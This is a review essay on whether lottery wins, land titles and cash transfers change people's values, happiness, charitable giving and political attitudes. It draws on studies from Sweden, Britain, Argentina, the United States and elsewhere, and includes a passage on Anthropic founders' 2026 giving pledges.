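Winners' wish to stay the same doesn't prove that they did. Nearly everyone in Sweden knows a story about a winner who wasted a fortune, and nearly all of Hedenus's interviewees told her one before explaining how differently they had behaved. These stories may have come from newspapers. Binde (2007), in *The Good, the Bad and the Unhappy*, analysed more than 2,000 Swedish articles about jackpots and big gambling wins and found that a main theme was wealth as a test of morals and character. If winners see their wealth this way, saying that money has changed them comes close to admitting that they failed the test.

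If winners think that a decent winner stays the same, they may play down the changes in their lives, both in interviews and on questionnaires. Sellerberg calls this a possible "continuity bias". Larsson also concedes that winners who moved abroad or ran into serious trouble may not have replied.

Winners seem to manage how they appear to others. Among the Swedes, 63 per cent said they sometimes avoided talking about what they had bought, so as not to seem ostentatious. Yet only 4 per cent said that other people's opinions had affected how they spent the money. Both could be true, since winners can buy what they want without talking about it. But in a Finnish study that Larsson describes, most of the 24 winners bought plainer cars than they wanted and could afford, so their purchases are a poor guide to their desires. A third of them hid the win even from their children.

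Other people's expectations may prevent change as well as disguise it. In Norway, researchers who surveyed 261 winners suggested that their strongest fear might be of losing their place among the people they knew. A winner who keeps the same friends and job for fear of seeming grand will go on hearing the same opinions and facing the same demands, and may keep the same values as a result. That stability would be real, but it would depend on the winner's surroundings and might not last if the winner lost those friends.

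Continuity bias, the wish to seem unchanged, can't explain all of the stability in winners' values. The strongest evidence for this comes from the larger Swedish survey of political and moral attitudes, in which moral views barely differed between bigger and smaller winners. Nobody had asked these people about lotteries or whether they had changed, so they had no particular reason to try to seem unchanged. Continuity bias may still explain a good part of what winners say about their identity.

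Sellerberg also objects that the research concentrates on what winners do and overlooks what they now know they could do. A winner who has never spent a krona of the prize may still speak up to a difficult boss, because losing the job would no longer be a disaster. Some of Hedenus's interviewees had tired of their managers and resigned, usually to look for another job. A colleague might think such a person had become bolder or less loyal, when they may only have stopped hiding what they thought.

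### Are winners happier?

The psychologist Philip Brickman's theory predicts that lottery winners won't stay more satisfied with their lives, even if their values stay the same and money helps them get what they want. As Replication Index (2026) explains it, people compare their lives with their own recent past instead of with a fixed ideal, so a better life pleases them only until they get used to it. In this theory, people's wants rise only to match their wealth, whereas Durkheim thought a rich person's wants would exceed it.

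Brickman and two colleagues tested the idea in their famous 1978 study, which compared 22 major winners of the Illinois lottery with 22 people from the same areas found in phone books. The winners were not significantly happier than the others, and did not recall having been happier in the past or expect to be happier in future. With samples this small, the result means very little. The average prize was worth $1.18 million at 2011 prices, and Lindqvist and colleagues calculate an effect on happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000. For the average prize, that is about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, so the prizes could have made people considerably less happy or a great deal happier.

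Later studies had more winners but much smaller prizes. In *Money and Mental Wellbeing* (2006), Gardner and Oswald followed Britons who had won between £1,000 and £120,000. They used the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ), which asks how often people have recently felt certain pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Two years after a win, winners' scores had improved by 1.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with those of people who had won little or nothing. Bénédicte Apouey and Andrew Clark extended this work in 2015 with more years of data. They also found better mental health and higher life satisfaction after two years, but no clear change after one.

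Mikael Lindahl had earlier studied Swedes who won prizes over a 13-year period. According to the systematic review *Income, Self-Rated Health, and Morbidity*, his study linked income gains to fewer symptoms of poor mental health. Peter Kuhn and colleagues found no significant change in happiness among winners of the Dutch Postcode Lottery six months after the draw. The table gives these results on the scale Lindqvist and colleagues used, alongside the results of their own survey.

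| Study and outcome | Winners | Average prize | Effect of $100,000 (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brickman, United States: happiness | 22 | $1,182,000 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Lindahl, Sweden: mental health | 626 | $5,600 | 0.280 | 0.124 |
| Gardner and Oswald, Britain: mental health after two years | 137 | $8,800 | 2.952 | 1.048 |
| Apouey and Clark, Britain: mental health after two years | 674 | $5,800 | 1.298 | 0.452 |
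| Apouey and Clark, Britain: life satisfaction after two years | 674 | $5,800 | 1.369 | 0.424 |
| Kuhn, Netherlands: happiness after six months | 223 | $22,500 | −0.112 | 0.216 |
| Lindqvist, Sweden: life satisfaction after 5 to 22 years | 2,589 | $106,000 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Lindqvist, Sweden: happiness after 5 to 22 years | 2,585 | $106,000 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lindqvist, Sweden: mental health after 5 to 22 years | 2,439 | $105,000 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

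The British estimates are so large because, like the one for party support, they scale up the effect of a few thousand dollars. Taken literally, the estimate of 2.952 means that $100,000 would lift an average person's mental health above that of 99 per cent of the population. Small sums may well do more good per dollar, for instance by clearing an overdraft. But when Lindqvist and colleagues left out their largest prizes, their estimates rose for only two of four outcomes, and not by nearly enough to match the British ones.

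Chance is a more likely explanation. Suppose the true effect on mental health were 0.044 SD per $100,000, the upper limit of the Swedish interval. The British studies and Lindahl's would then have had at most a 7 per cent chance of finding a significant effect, barely above the 5 per cent expected if money had no effect. Any significant estimate they produced would be at least five times too large. This argument assumes that effects soon after a win are not much larger than those a decade later. If they were, we would expect them to be largest in the first year, but Apouey and Clark found the reverse.

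The Dutch study had a better comparison group because it compared players in the same lottery and adjusted for how many tickets they held. The estimated change for an average-sized prize is about −0.03 SD, and the interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.07 SD.

German evidence is mixed. The World Database of Happiness summarises an early analysis by Oswald and Winkelmann in which the life satisfaction of people with larger wins fell by about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale, both six and 18 months afterwards, though neither change was significant. In *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, which uses newer data, they report that winning makes people more satisfied with their income, a result they find more in line with common sense.

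### More satisfied, but not clearly happier

The long-run Swedish survey by Lindqvist and colleagues is by far the best evidence, because it combines large prizes with a fair comparison. The same lottery players answered the questions about wellbeing and those about politics and morals. They rated how satisfied they were with their lives these days and how happy they were, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A version of the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ) measured their mental health.

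Winning $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 points on the 11-point scale. The effect was small but statistically significant, even after correcting for the number of outcomes. On the yearly-income scale used earlier for political opinions, it was about as large as the gap in satisfaction between richer and poorer people. The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction and could be due to chance. They were only about a third as large as the corresponding gaps between richer and poorer people.

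People who are satisfied with their lives nearly always call themselves happy too (the two answers had a correlation of 0.86), but winning the lottery had a significantly larger effect on satisfaction than on happiness. In an article from the Swedish Institute for Social Research at Stockholm University, Lindqvist suggests that happiness depends mostly on how people feel at the moment, while satisfaction may be about "having what you think you can demand of life".

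In an overview for Warwick Business School, Powdthavee compares the Swedish result with an American finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton. Above an income of about $75,000, people's judgements of their lives kept improving as they earned more, but their daily emotions did not. That threshold can't fully account for the Swedish result, because lottery money affected satisfaction and happiness differently at all levels of income.

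Most of the gain in life satisfaction came from people's finances. Winning $100,000 raised satisfaction with personal finances by 0.067 SD, nearly twice the effect on life satisfaction. Among people equally satisfied with their finances, the effect of the prize on life satisfaction was 73 per cent smaller. Winners were not measurably more satisfied with their health, friends, relatives, neighbourhood or Swedish society, and only slightly more so with their spare time.

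They also weren't clearly more satisfied with their homes, which is odd, since redecorating and furnishing were among winners' most common purchases in the 2005 survey. Perhaps their standards rose as their homes improved. If so, they did adapt as Brickman described, but only in some parts of their lives.

The gain in life satisfaction lasted. The estimate was 0.058 SD among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, if anything larger than the average. This is evidence against the idea that winners fully adapt to their wealth, and against Durkheim's prediction that the newly rich grow less content, at least for prizes of this size. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*, a later study of the same players, found no significant effect on their long-term health.

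The effect on satisfaction with finances weakened over the years, as one would expect when the money runs down, but the effect on life satisfaction did not. If finances were the whole explanation, both effects should have weakened. However, early and late winners are different people, and the estimates are too uncertain to conclude much from the difference.

### What satisfaction can reveal about values

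When people rate their lives, they compare what they have with what they think they should have. A higher rating can therefore come from a better life or from a different standard. For example, a carpenter who worries about his pension might win $200,000, stop worrying and rate his life at 8 instead of 7. His aims are the same, and the money helped him meet them. Another winner might have judged her life by what she did for the local tenants' association. After her win she moves away, takes up golf and gradually stops caring about the tenants, and her rating also rises from 7 to 8. A survey would record the same gain for both, though only her values have changed.

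An unchanged rating would be just as ambiguous. A winner who gets used to a bigger flat and a better car may feel no more satisfied than before, yet hold the same convictions about what is right and what makes a life worthwhile. Brickman's theory concerns how much comfort people take for granted, not what they care about. So the lack of complete adaptation does not show that values are stable, just as finding it would not have shown that money changes them.

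The Swedish results make the carpenter the more plausible case. Winners felt better mostly about their finances, which a prize directly improves. If they had taken up new aims centred on wealth, more of them would probably also say that money is indispensable for happiness, but the survey found no clear sign of that.

The wellbeing questions measured how satisfied people were with each part of their lives, not how much each part mattered to them. A winner who had begun to rank comfort above friendship could have given the same answers as before. The 2005 survey did ask winners what was most important to them at the moment. More than half said being with family and friends, and fewer than one in ten said growing as a person. But the researchers asked only once, after the win, and had no answers from ordinary players for comparison.

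## Giving and sharing after a windfall

A winner who came to value comfort above friendship would probably give less away, so researchers who study gifts may notice a change in values that they would miss by asking about satisfaction. But a windfall also makes giving easier, so winners may give more money than before without caring more about anyone. They may also give away a smaller share of their wealth while caring about others as much as before.

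The simplest measure of generosity is the amount a person gives. Another is the share of their income or wealth that they give. Researchers can also offer rich and poor people the same chance to help with a fixed amount of effort, such as by walking to the postbox with a stranger's letter. This comes closest to measuring how much people care, provided that the effort feels about the same to everyone. A three-minute walk probably does, whereas giving ten pounds is a bigger sacrifice for someone who is behind with the rent.

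### More money, smaller share

Suppose a woman divides her yearly income between her own spending (c) and gifts to a children's hospital (g), and tries to maximise:

2√c + k × ln(g)

The number k is how much she cares about the hospital. Extra pounds lose their value to her faster as gifts than as her own spending. At her best choice:

1 ÷ √c = k ÷ g, so g = k × √c

Let k be 10. On an income of £24,000, she spends £22,500 on herself and gives £1,500, or 6.3 per cent. A prize then raises her income to £93,000 a year, and she spends £90,000 on herself and gives £3,000, or 3.2 per cent. Her gift has doubled but is about half as large a share of her income, even though k is still 10. If the money had made her care less, so that k fell to 8, she would still give about £2,400, which is £900 more than before she won.

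The share of income a winner gives away doesn't have to fall as she gets richer. If she valued her own spending logarithmically, as she does her giving, she would give the same share at every income. If the value of extra spending on herself fell faster than that, the share would rise. So neither the amount she gives nor the share can show by itself whether her values have changed.

People offered real prizes behave much like the woman in the example. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021) describes an experiment in which people promised part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people at each level. Those playing for larger prizes promised more euros but a smaller share of the prize. Those playing for €1,000, about a month's pay for people their age, still promised roughly 20 per cent of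 it. The stakes can hardly have changed anyone's values during the experiment.

### What winners give to charity

The longest record of winners' donations comes from Norway. In *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving*, Geys and Sørensen (2025) used official data from 1993 to 2021 and found that small wins had no meaningful effect on giving. Wins above $10,000 made people more likely to donate, and this effect was long-lasting. Those who donated also gave more, both in total and as a share of their annual income.

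Geys and Sørensen explain the rising share of income given away by suggesting that people treat a large win as a long-term addition to their income, not that they become more generous. A man who earns $50,000 a year might give away 1 per cent, or $500. If he wins $100,000 and thinks of it as an extra $6,000 a year, he can keep giving 1 per cent, which is now $560. If his recorded income is still $50,000, his share appears to have risen to 1.12 per cent, though he is following the same rule.

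In *Wealth and Charitable Giving*, Kotsadam and Somville (2024) offered winners and losers of a large housing lottery in Ethiopia the chance to give to charities. The winners had become much wealthier but were no more likely to donate than the losers. They gave slightly more money, but no more in proportion to their income. The researchers conclude that wealthier people do not become more selfish. Because the winners' new wealth was in housing, they may have had little more cash to spare than the losers, which could explain why they responded less than the Norwegians did.

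Results from the same Ethiopian housing lottery partly match the Swedish ones, in which winners opposed taxes on their own wealth but did not measurably change their moral views. *Does Wealth Reduce Support for Redistribution?* (Andersen, Franklin and colleagues, 2023) found that winning did not affect people's aversion to inequality or their general attitude to redistribution, but made them less willing to tax homeowners. Unlike the Swedish winners, the Ethiopian winners put less emphasis on luck in explaining how people fare economically.

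One study came close to holding the cost of giving fixed. In *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008) surveyed households for a study of the Dutch Postcode Lottery and let them donate their survey fee to charity. Winners were more likely than others to donate it, but those who had won more were no more likely to donate than those who had won less. If winners gave up the fee because they no longer needed it, the biggest winners should have given it up most often. Perhaps winning any amount puts people in a generous mood, or makes them feel they should share their luck.

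When the Charities Aid Foundation polled people in Britain, only 15 per cent disagreed that lottery winners should use some of the money to help those less fortunate. About 37 per cent said they would like to set up a charity or foundation if they won. The respondents weren't giving away real money, so the poll is better evidence of what people expect of winners than of what winners do.

### Spouses, relatives and friends

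Researchers know much less about gifts to relatives and friends, which are probably the first gifts many winners consider. Tax registers show when a winner buys a new house or earns a lower salary, but not when they write a cheque to a sister.

*Altruism, Insurance, and Costly Solidarity Commitments*, a set of research slides, describes a 2009 study of 320 households in four villages. The researchers surveyed the households every two months and gave some of them prizes by lottery, announcing 20 winners publicly in each round and telling 20 others in private. Households shared publicly known winnings only if they exchanged gifts with a small number of people. The researchers suggest that when everyone can see a windfall, social pressure may crowd out the wish to help those who need it most. If so, a winner might be generous when the prize is secret and give nothing when the whole village knows,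 even though their feelings towards their neighbours are the same.

The Swedish registers offer much better evidence on sharing within marriages. Cesarini and colleagues found that for every 100 kronor won, married winners' yearly earnings fell by 0.98 kronor and their spouses' by 0.52. J-PAL's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply?*, which summarises a 2015 draft, puts the spouses' figure at 0.46. The winners' earnings fell significantly more than their spouses' (p = 0.045). If couples pooled all their money and decided everything as one unit, it would make no difference which of them had won.

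Bank balances show the same pattern. Winners held 72 per cent of the prize money still visible in the couple's registered wealth in the Triss lottery, 78 per cent in Kombi and 85 per cent in the lottery run through savings accounts. The Triss figure may be lower because couples sometimes buy those tickets together and only one partner goes on television.

These numbers don't show that winning made anyone less generous at home. Spouses accounted for about a third of the drop in couples' earnings, so they got a real share of the benefit. Money in one person's name can also pay for a family holiday or a shared kitchen. And the study doesn't compare how couples divided their money before and after the win, so a husband who kept most of a prize in his own account may always have done the same with his salary.

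### Ten thousand dollars from strangers

Dwyer, Dunn and colleagues (2023) could follow the money more closely in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* because they handed it out themselves. Two wealthy donors provided $10,000 for each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. According to Big Think, the participants had answered a call on the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, for a vaguely described "mystery" experiment. They had to spend all the money within three months.

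On average, the windfall recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers had asked half of them to post their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep theirs private. They preregistered a prediction that the public group would be more generous, but the two groups spent similar amounts on others. Concern for reputation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the generosity, though even the private group knew that the researchers would see what they did.

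The $6,400 is harder to interpret than the $1,700 because purchases that benefit other people, such as a family dinner, can also benefit the buyer. People who follow TED and volunteer for a mystery experiment may also be unusually public-spirited. The three-month limit ruled out long-term saving, whereas Swedish and American lottery winners save much of their money. The experiment shows that people can be generous after receiving a large sum, but not whether they were more or less generous than before.

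People may also feel expected to share money they receive as a gift. *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm* (2019) reports an experiment that randomly varied how much participants earned and how much they received as a windfall bonus. Only the bonuses increased donations. If this holds outside the laboratory, lottery winners may give more than people who feel they have earned an equal fortune.

### Are richer people less ethical?

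The psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues became well known for claiming that richer people behave less ethically than poorer ones. Psychologists suggested that affluence reduces empathy while hardship strengthens it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) review later research in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. Two attempts to replicate one of the early studies failed, and most of the newer studies found that people of higher status were, if anything, more helpful. But richer people may exaggerate their kindness in surveys, and they can afford to give more in experiments that involve money.

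Andreoni and colleagues avoided both problems by delivering letters to the wrong address. In a medium-sized Dutch city, they picked 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. Each household received a partly see-through envelope addressed to someone else, containing a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. The households didn't know they were in an experiment, and forwarding the letter took about three minutes.

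| Contents of the envelope | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Card of no use to the finder | 85.6% | 47.8% |
| Both types together | 81% | 38% |

The researchers ruled out several mundane explanations. Postal workers in poor districts were not losing the letters, since only one of 85 correctly addressed envelopes went missing. Nor did poor households fail to return letters mainly because the grandson seemed better off than they were. When the postcard said he was struggling to pay his bills, 53 per cent of poor households returned it, not significantly more than before.

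Shortage of money seems to affect whether people return an envelope. With each week since payday, poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to do so, while rich households showed no such trend. It is more likely that people worrying about bills have less attention to spare for a stranger's post than that their values decline every month and recover on payday.

It is less clear how much of the gap this explains. *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, an earlier version of the work by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, concluded that rich and poor cared equally about others after accounting for need and financial pressure. NYU Abu Dhabi likewise announced that poor households were about as likely as rich ones to return envelopes just after payday. But in the 2021 analysis, a 31-point gap remains for the card envelopes even after these adjustments, and the researchers say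 they cannot identify its cause.

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that the rich are generally less helpful, at least for one small favour in one Dutch city. But like any comparison of rich and poor, it does not show what getting rich does to people, because reliable people may be more likely to prosper. Piff's claim has the same problem, since ruthless people might get rich more easily.

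### Promises made before the money arrives

A pledge made before a windfall is an imperfect test of whether someone's values stay the same afterwards, because people are more generous with money they don't yet have. David Reinstein of the University of Exeter and colleagues asked people in five experiments to donate from small lottery winnings. Those asked before the draw were 23 per cent more likely to commit to a donation than those asked after they had won, and they committed 25 per cent more. If someone pledges half of a future fortune but gives only a third, some of the shortfall may come from this common reluctance to give away money already in hand, rather than from a change in their values.

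There is little good evidence on whether people keep pledges to give away their wealth once they are rich. The largest current case is the AI company Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven cofounders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, worth $112 billion in total at the offer price. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no decision yet on amounts, timing or recipients. The founders cannot sell some of their shares for up to a year, so it is too early to know what they will do. They were also already billionaires on paper by January 2026, when chief executive Dario Amodei set out the pledge in an essay, so they did not make the promise before they were rich.

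Even if Anthropic's founders keep their giving pledge in full, it will mainly test their attachment to money. Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share.

Anthropic's employees are a larger group, and many of them are about to become millionaires. About half take part in a donation programme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. A long-serving employee who gives up $1,000 in shares therefore sends $4,000 to charity. Such generous matching might persuade even people who care only moderately about the cause. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

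Past fortunes give some reason to doubt that wealthy donors will follow through. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, says in the same article that large charitable sums are hard to put to use. A donor may therefore fall behind on a pledge for lack of good projects to fund, even if their commitment has not weakened.

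## Windfalls that did not come from individual lottery wins

People who come into resources in other ways mostly change no more in outlook than lottery winners do. Adults who receive regular payments, for example, keep roughly the politics they had. This makes it less likely that winners change so little because they know their money came from a draw and many have heard stories about winners who went wrong. The main exception comes from a squatter settlement outside Buenos Aires, where the windfall was legal title to land rather than cash.

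### How some squatters became owners

In 1981, about 1,800 landless families occupied two stretches of wasteland in San Francisco Solano, in greater Buenos Aires. They had organised through the Catholic Church and divided the land into small urban plots straight away to keep it from becoming a shantytown. They thought the state owned the land, but it consisted of 13 tracts with different private owners.

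Three years later, the provincial congress passed a law to compensate the owners and transfer the land to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the compensation, and the families on their tracts received titles between 1989 and 1991. The other five went to court. One settled, which led to more titles in 1997 and 1998, but the remaining four cases were still open in 2004.

Nobody could have known in 1981 which owners would sue, so luck largely decided which families got a title. *Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) uses this to compare neighbours who arrived at the same time and in the same circumstances. In early 2003, interviewers visited 448 plots in the larger of the two areas without knowing which plots had titles or what the researchers were testing. The main analysis covers the 313 households that had moved in before the owners made their decisions.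 Earlier checks had found that families offered a title were similar in age, nationality and schooling to families who were not, though those without an offer had slightly bigger plots.

Some families who could have had a title never got one, because they had died, moved away or not finished the paperwork. People who finish paperwork may see the world differently from people who don't, so the researchers compared families by whether the land was available to them, not by whether they completed the process. Leaving out the adjustments for household and plot characteristics, the calculation is:

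effect of a title = difference between families with and without an offer ÷ share of offers that led to a title

In the study area, 592 of 672 offers, or 88 per cent, led to a title. If families with an offer were 12 percentage points more likely to hold some belief, the estimated effect of a title would be 12 ÷ 0.88, or about 14 points.

### Beliefs moved, but values did not clearly follow

The interviewers asked four questions about how the world works. The table shows the percentage of people who gave the answer that Di Tella and colleagues considered more favourable to a market economy. The last column gives the estimated effect of a title in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

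| Belief | No title | Title | Greater Buenos Aires | Effect of a title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed without a large group behind them | 32.2 | 43.9 | 44.0 | 14.4 (6.4) |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 20.2 (6.3) |
| People who work hard end up better off | 73.7 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 7.2 (5.6) |
| Other people can be trusted | 29.5 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 10.8 (6.3) |

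Counting one point for each of these answers gives a score from 0 to 4. The average was 1.84 among families without a land title, 2.30 among those with one and 2.34 in the wider city. *The Formation of Beliefs*, the version published in 2007, puts the gap between the two groups of squatters at 20 per cent, down from 25 per cent in the draft. The shift is roughly half a standard deviation, whereas Swedish lottery prizes had no detectable effect on an index of similar questions.

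The evidence is weaker than a sample of 313 households suggests, because about a dozen owners each made one decision that applied to everybody on their land. If one tract had an unusually active parish priest, its residents might have answered differently for reasons unrelated to titles. Di Tella and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for similarities among people on the same tract, but the usual correction is unreliable with so few tracts. Only the result on money would clearly remain significant after adjusting for the number of questions, which was four. The result on trust is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level even without that adjustment.

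Di Tella and colleagues also asked four questions about how things ought to be, which they treat as a measure of values:

- whether it is fair to pay a fast, punctual bricklayer more than a slower one who has a larger family to support
- how much the government should cut education to help flood victims
- whether it should tax the rich and give the money to the poor
- whether it is right for a family to occupy land that its owner isn't using

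Families with and without titles answered almost identically, with estimated differences ranging from −3.4 to 1.2 percentage points. Everyone in the settlement had first-hand experience of occupying land, the subject of one question. Families who now owned their plots had an obvious interest in condemning squatters, but they were no more likely to do so.

Each of these estimates has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so a moderate shift on any one question could have gone unnoticed. Combining the answers gives a more precise estimate. A title raised the belief score by 0.53 points and changed the equivalent score for values by −0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.29 to 0.27. Values could have moved half as much as beliefs, but probably did not move equally far. The questions on floods and taxes are also closer to policy opinions than to values, so only two questions deal directly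 with right and wrong.

By contrast, *The Virtuous Cycle of Property* (Dari‐Mattiacci and Fabbri, 2019), another study of land rights, found that giving people formal property rights made them more inclined to respect the property of others. This respect is closer to a moral attitude than anything that changed in Solano.

The question about money and happiness is also hard to classify. It sounds factual, but someone who comes to think that money matters for happiness may also come to want it more. This question produced the strongest of the Argentine results, and the one that could most easily reflect a change in what people think is worth having.

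### Why a title might do what cash does not

Higher earnings probably don't explain the change. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2005), who studied the same settlement, found that families with land titles invested more in their houses, had smaller households and gave their children a better education. These families did not earn more from work, and their access to credit improved only modestly. The effect on beliefs also remained about as large after allowing for differences in income, schooling and house size.

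Without a land title, a family lives on land that a court might still return to its owner, and they could lose everything they spend on the house. Di Tella and colleagues consider two ways that getting a title could affect beliefs. People may learn from what happens to them, or they may adopt convenient beliefs.

They think learning explains the evidence poorly. The two groups lived side by side, talked to their neighbours equally often and looked the same to employers, so they had access to similar information. The squatters had also succeeded by acting together, and families with titles had gained the most from it. If experience explained their beliefs, those families should have believed most strongly in acting together, but they were more likely than families without titles to say that people can succeed alone.

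Convenience explains this better. A family still waiting for a title may need its neighbours, so it's useful to believe in the group, while an owner can improve the house alone. People who have missed out on property can also take some comfort in thinking that money isn't important. The researchers argue that beliefs are easier to bend than values. They give the example of someone who disapproves of materialism but has trouble making himself work. If he persuades himself that everybody else is looking out for themselves, he'll find it easier to put in long hours, while still thinking that this is a bad way to run a society.

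There may have been less self-deception than this suggests, because people with and without deeds could both be describing their own situations accurately. Someone whose home depends on a collective struggle probably does need a group, while a neighbour who holds the deeds to his home may not.

The survey also doesn't show which group changed. Becoming an owner may have made people more trusting, or 20 years of waiting while the neighbours got their titles may have made those without titles less trusting. EGAP's *Brief 33*, a summary from a network of political scientists, describes another study that checked for this. A lottery allocated the property rights in that study, and the people who lost closely resembled members of neighbouring groups, so there was no sign that resentment explained the result. The only outside comparison for Solano is the population of greater Buenos Aires, most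 of whom lived very different lives.

The contrast with Sweden has other possible explanations. A land title lasts, but many Swedish winners had spent much of their money by the time they answered the survey. The squatters were also far poorer and had little schooling. The Ethiopian housing lottery also shifted beliefs about luck, but it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations because its winners were also people in a poor country who had gained property.

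### A thousand dollars a month

An American experiment comes closer to separating the effects of poverty from those of property, because it gave poor people cash. Non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. The difference was $11,400 a year, nearly twice what a Swedish winner could draw each year by spreading $100,000 over two decades. The researchers' registered plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, sets out how they would analyse political and social attitudes.

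Political preferences largely stayed the same. Americans with higher incomes tend to be more conservative on economic questions, but *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the money did not make recipients more conservative on them. Trust in government, political polarisation and support for democracy did not change either. This fits the Swedish results, but it is a weaker test of self-interest because the payments were tax-free and temporary, so recipients had no new fortune to protect from a wealth tax.

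The interviews had similar results. OpenResearch, which ran the study, reports in its *Key Findings* on political attitudes that almost every recipient said the money had not changed their political participation. One woman who did start going to political events said a friend from her volunteer work at a health clinic had introduced her to people who were involved.

Recipients did rate both their own racial group and others slightly more warmly, by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and thought better of their state's governor. The researchers suspect mood misattribution, in which people who feel good for one reason give more favourable answers about something unrelated. If so, the warmth should have been temporary, because Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' wellbeing was higher in the first year and then returned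 to the level of the comparison group.

The nearest thing to a change in values was in attitudes to work. Recipients were more likely to see work as important for individuals and society, or to think that people should have to work to qualify for government programmes. The website for OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* describes this as an increased belief in the "intrinsic value of work". The finding is some evidence against a worry that OpenResearch attributes to critics of unconditional payments, that work will come to seem less essential to people's identity and their contribution to society.

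Yet in the second and third years, recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job and were employed for roughly eight fewer days a year, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment. Anyone inferring their values from their employment records would have got the direction of the change wrong. However, the shift in what they said may not be a real change of values, because people who receive money without working for it may feel they need to show they aren't idle.

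### Parents, children and voting

All the recipients in that experiment were adults. If people's outlook largely sets in childhood and adolescence, extra money should affect children more than their parents. Akee and colleagues report roughly this in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, an American study of Eastern Cherokee families who began to receive regular, unconditional payments after a casino opened on their reservation. They found that the payments had no effect on whether parents voted, whatever their previous income, but that children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults.

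The casino money was not randomly assigned, so this result depends on more assumptions than a lottery study does. It also differs from the Swedish evidence on winners' children. Brännlund and colleagues can rule out an increase of more than 0.6 percentage points in those children's national election turnout per $100,000 a parent won. The two findings may still be compatible, because about 87 per cent of the Swedish children voted anyway, which left little room for an increase, and most of them had probably not grown up poor.

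Even if the Cherokee result is right, a child may do better at school and vote as an adult because her parents worry less about bills, with much the same values she would have had without the money.

A basic-income experiment in Finland seems to have raised turnout among adults on benefits (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2022). Brännlund and colleagues say that Hirvonen's team attributes this to better social capital, roughly people's trust in others and ties to them, and not to the income itself. The American payments had no such effect on voting, but unlike the Finnish money, they didn't come from the state. OpenResearch suggests that government payments may change people's politics because recipients give the government credit for them, which they wouldn't do for a cheque from a charity.

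### Land in Georgia

Winning land doesn't seem to change people in every setting. The state of Georgia distributed land by lottery in the early nineteenth century, and *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship* (Poulos, 2023) summarises later research on it. Winning in 1805 or 1807 had no effect on whether people stood for or held public office, much as winning money had no effect on whether Swedes stood.

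There are no records of what the Georgia winners believed, so their case can't directly contradict the Argentine result. The prizes also differed, because Georgia did not require winners to settle on their land, which made a plot closer to cash than to a secure home.

By 1820, winners of the 1805 lottery who were near the middle of the wealth distribution were about $170 better off, measured by the value of the people they enslaved. Stable values can be terrible. These men lived in a society that treated owning people as a normal way to hold wealth, and a windfall gave them no reason to question it.

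The effects don't seem to have reached later generations. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) traced people who had entered the 1832 lottery and found no evidence that winning affected the wealth, literacy or occupations of their descendants. The study did not measure what the descendants cared about. Mistakes in matching names between old records could also have hidden a small effect.

### When a whole province wins

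Winners of the Spanish Christmas lottery tend to live near each other, and a single province can receive prizes worth up to 3 per cent of its GDP. Bagues and Esteve-Volart (2016), whose study Brännlund and colleagues describe, found that support for the politicians in power rose in provinces that won. The increase was larger when those politicians were on the right, but that difference could be due to chance.

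A windfall this large affects people who never bought a ticket. A builder in a winning town may get more work and conclude that the government is managing the economy well. Voters could also just be in a good mood, like the Americans who thought better of their governors. In both cases, they can become more satisfied with the current government without changing their minds about what a government should do. Because the study compares provinces, it can't show whether the winners or their neighbours switched their votes.

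### What might make beliefs move

Cash alone did little to change adults' political outlook in Sweden or the United States. The windfalls that did have an effect involved children, people who had gained a new legal or social position, or people who shared the gain with everyone around them. The idea that any of these conditions caused the effect is still a conjecture, because none of the studies varied the condition while keeping the size and type of windfall the same.

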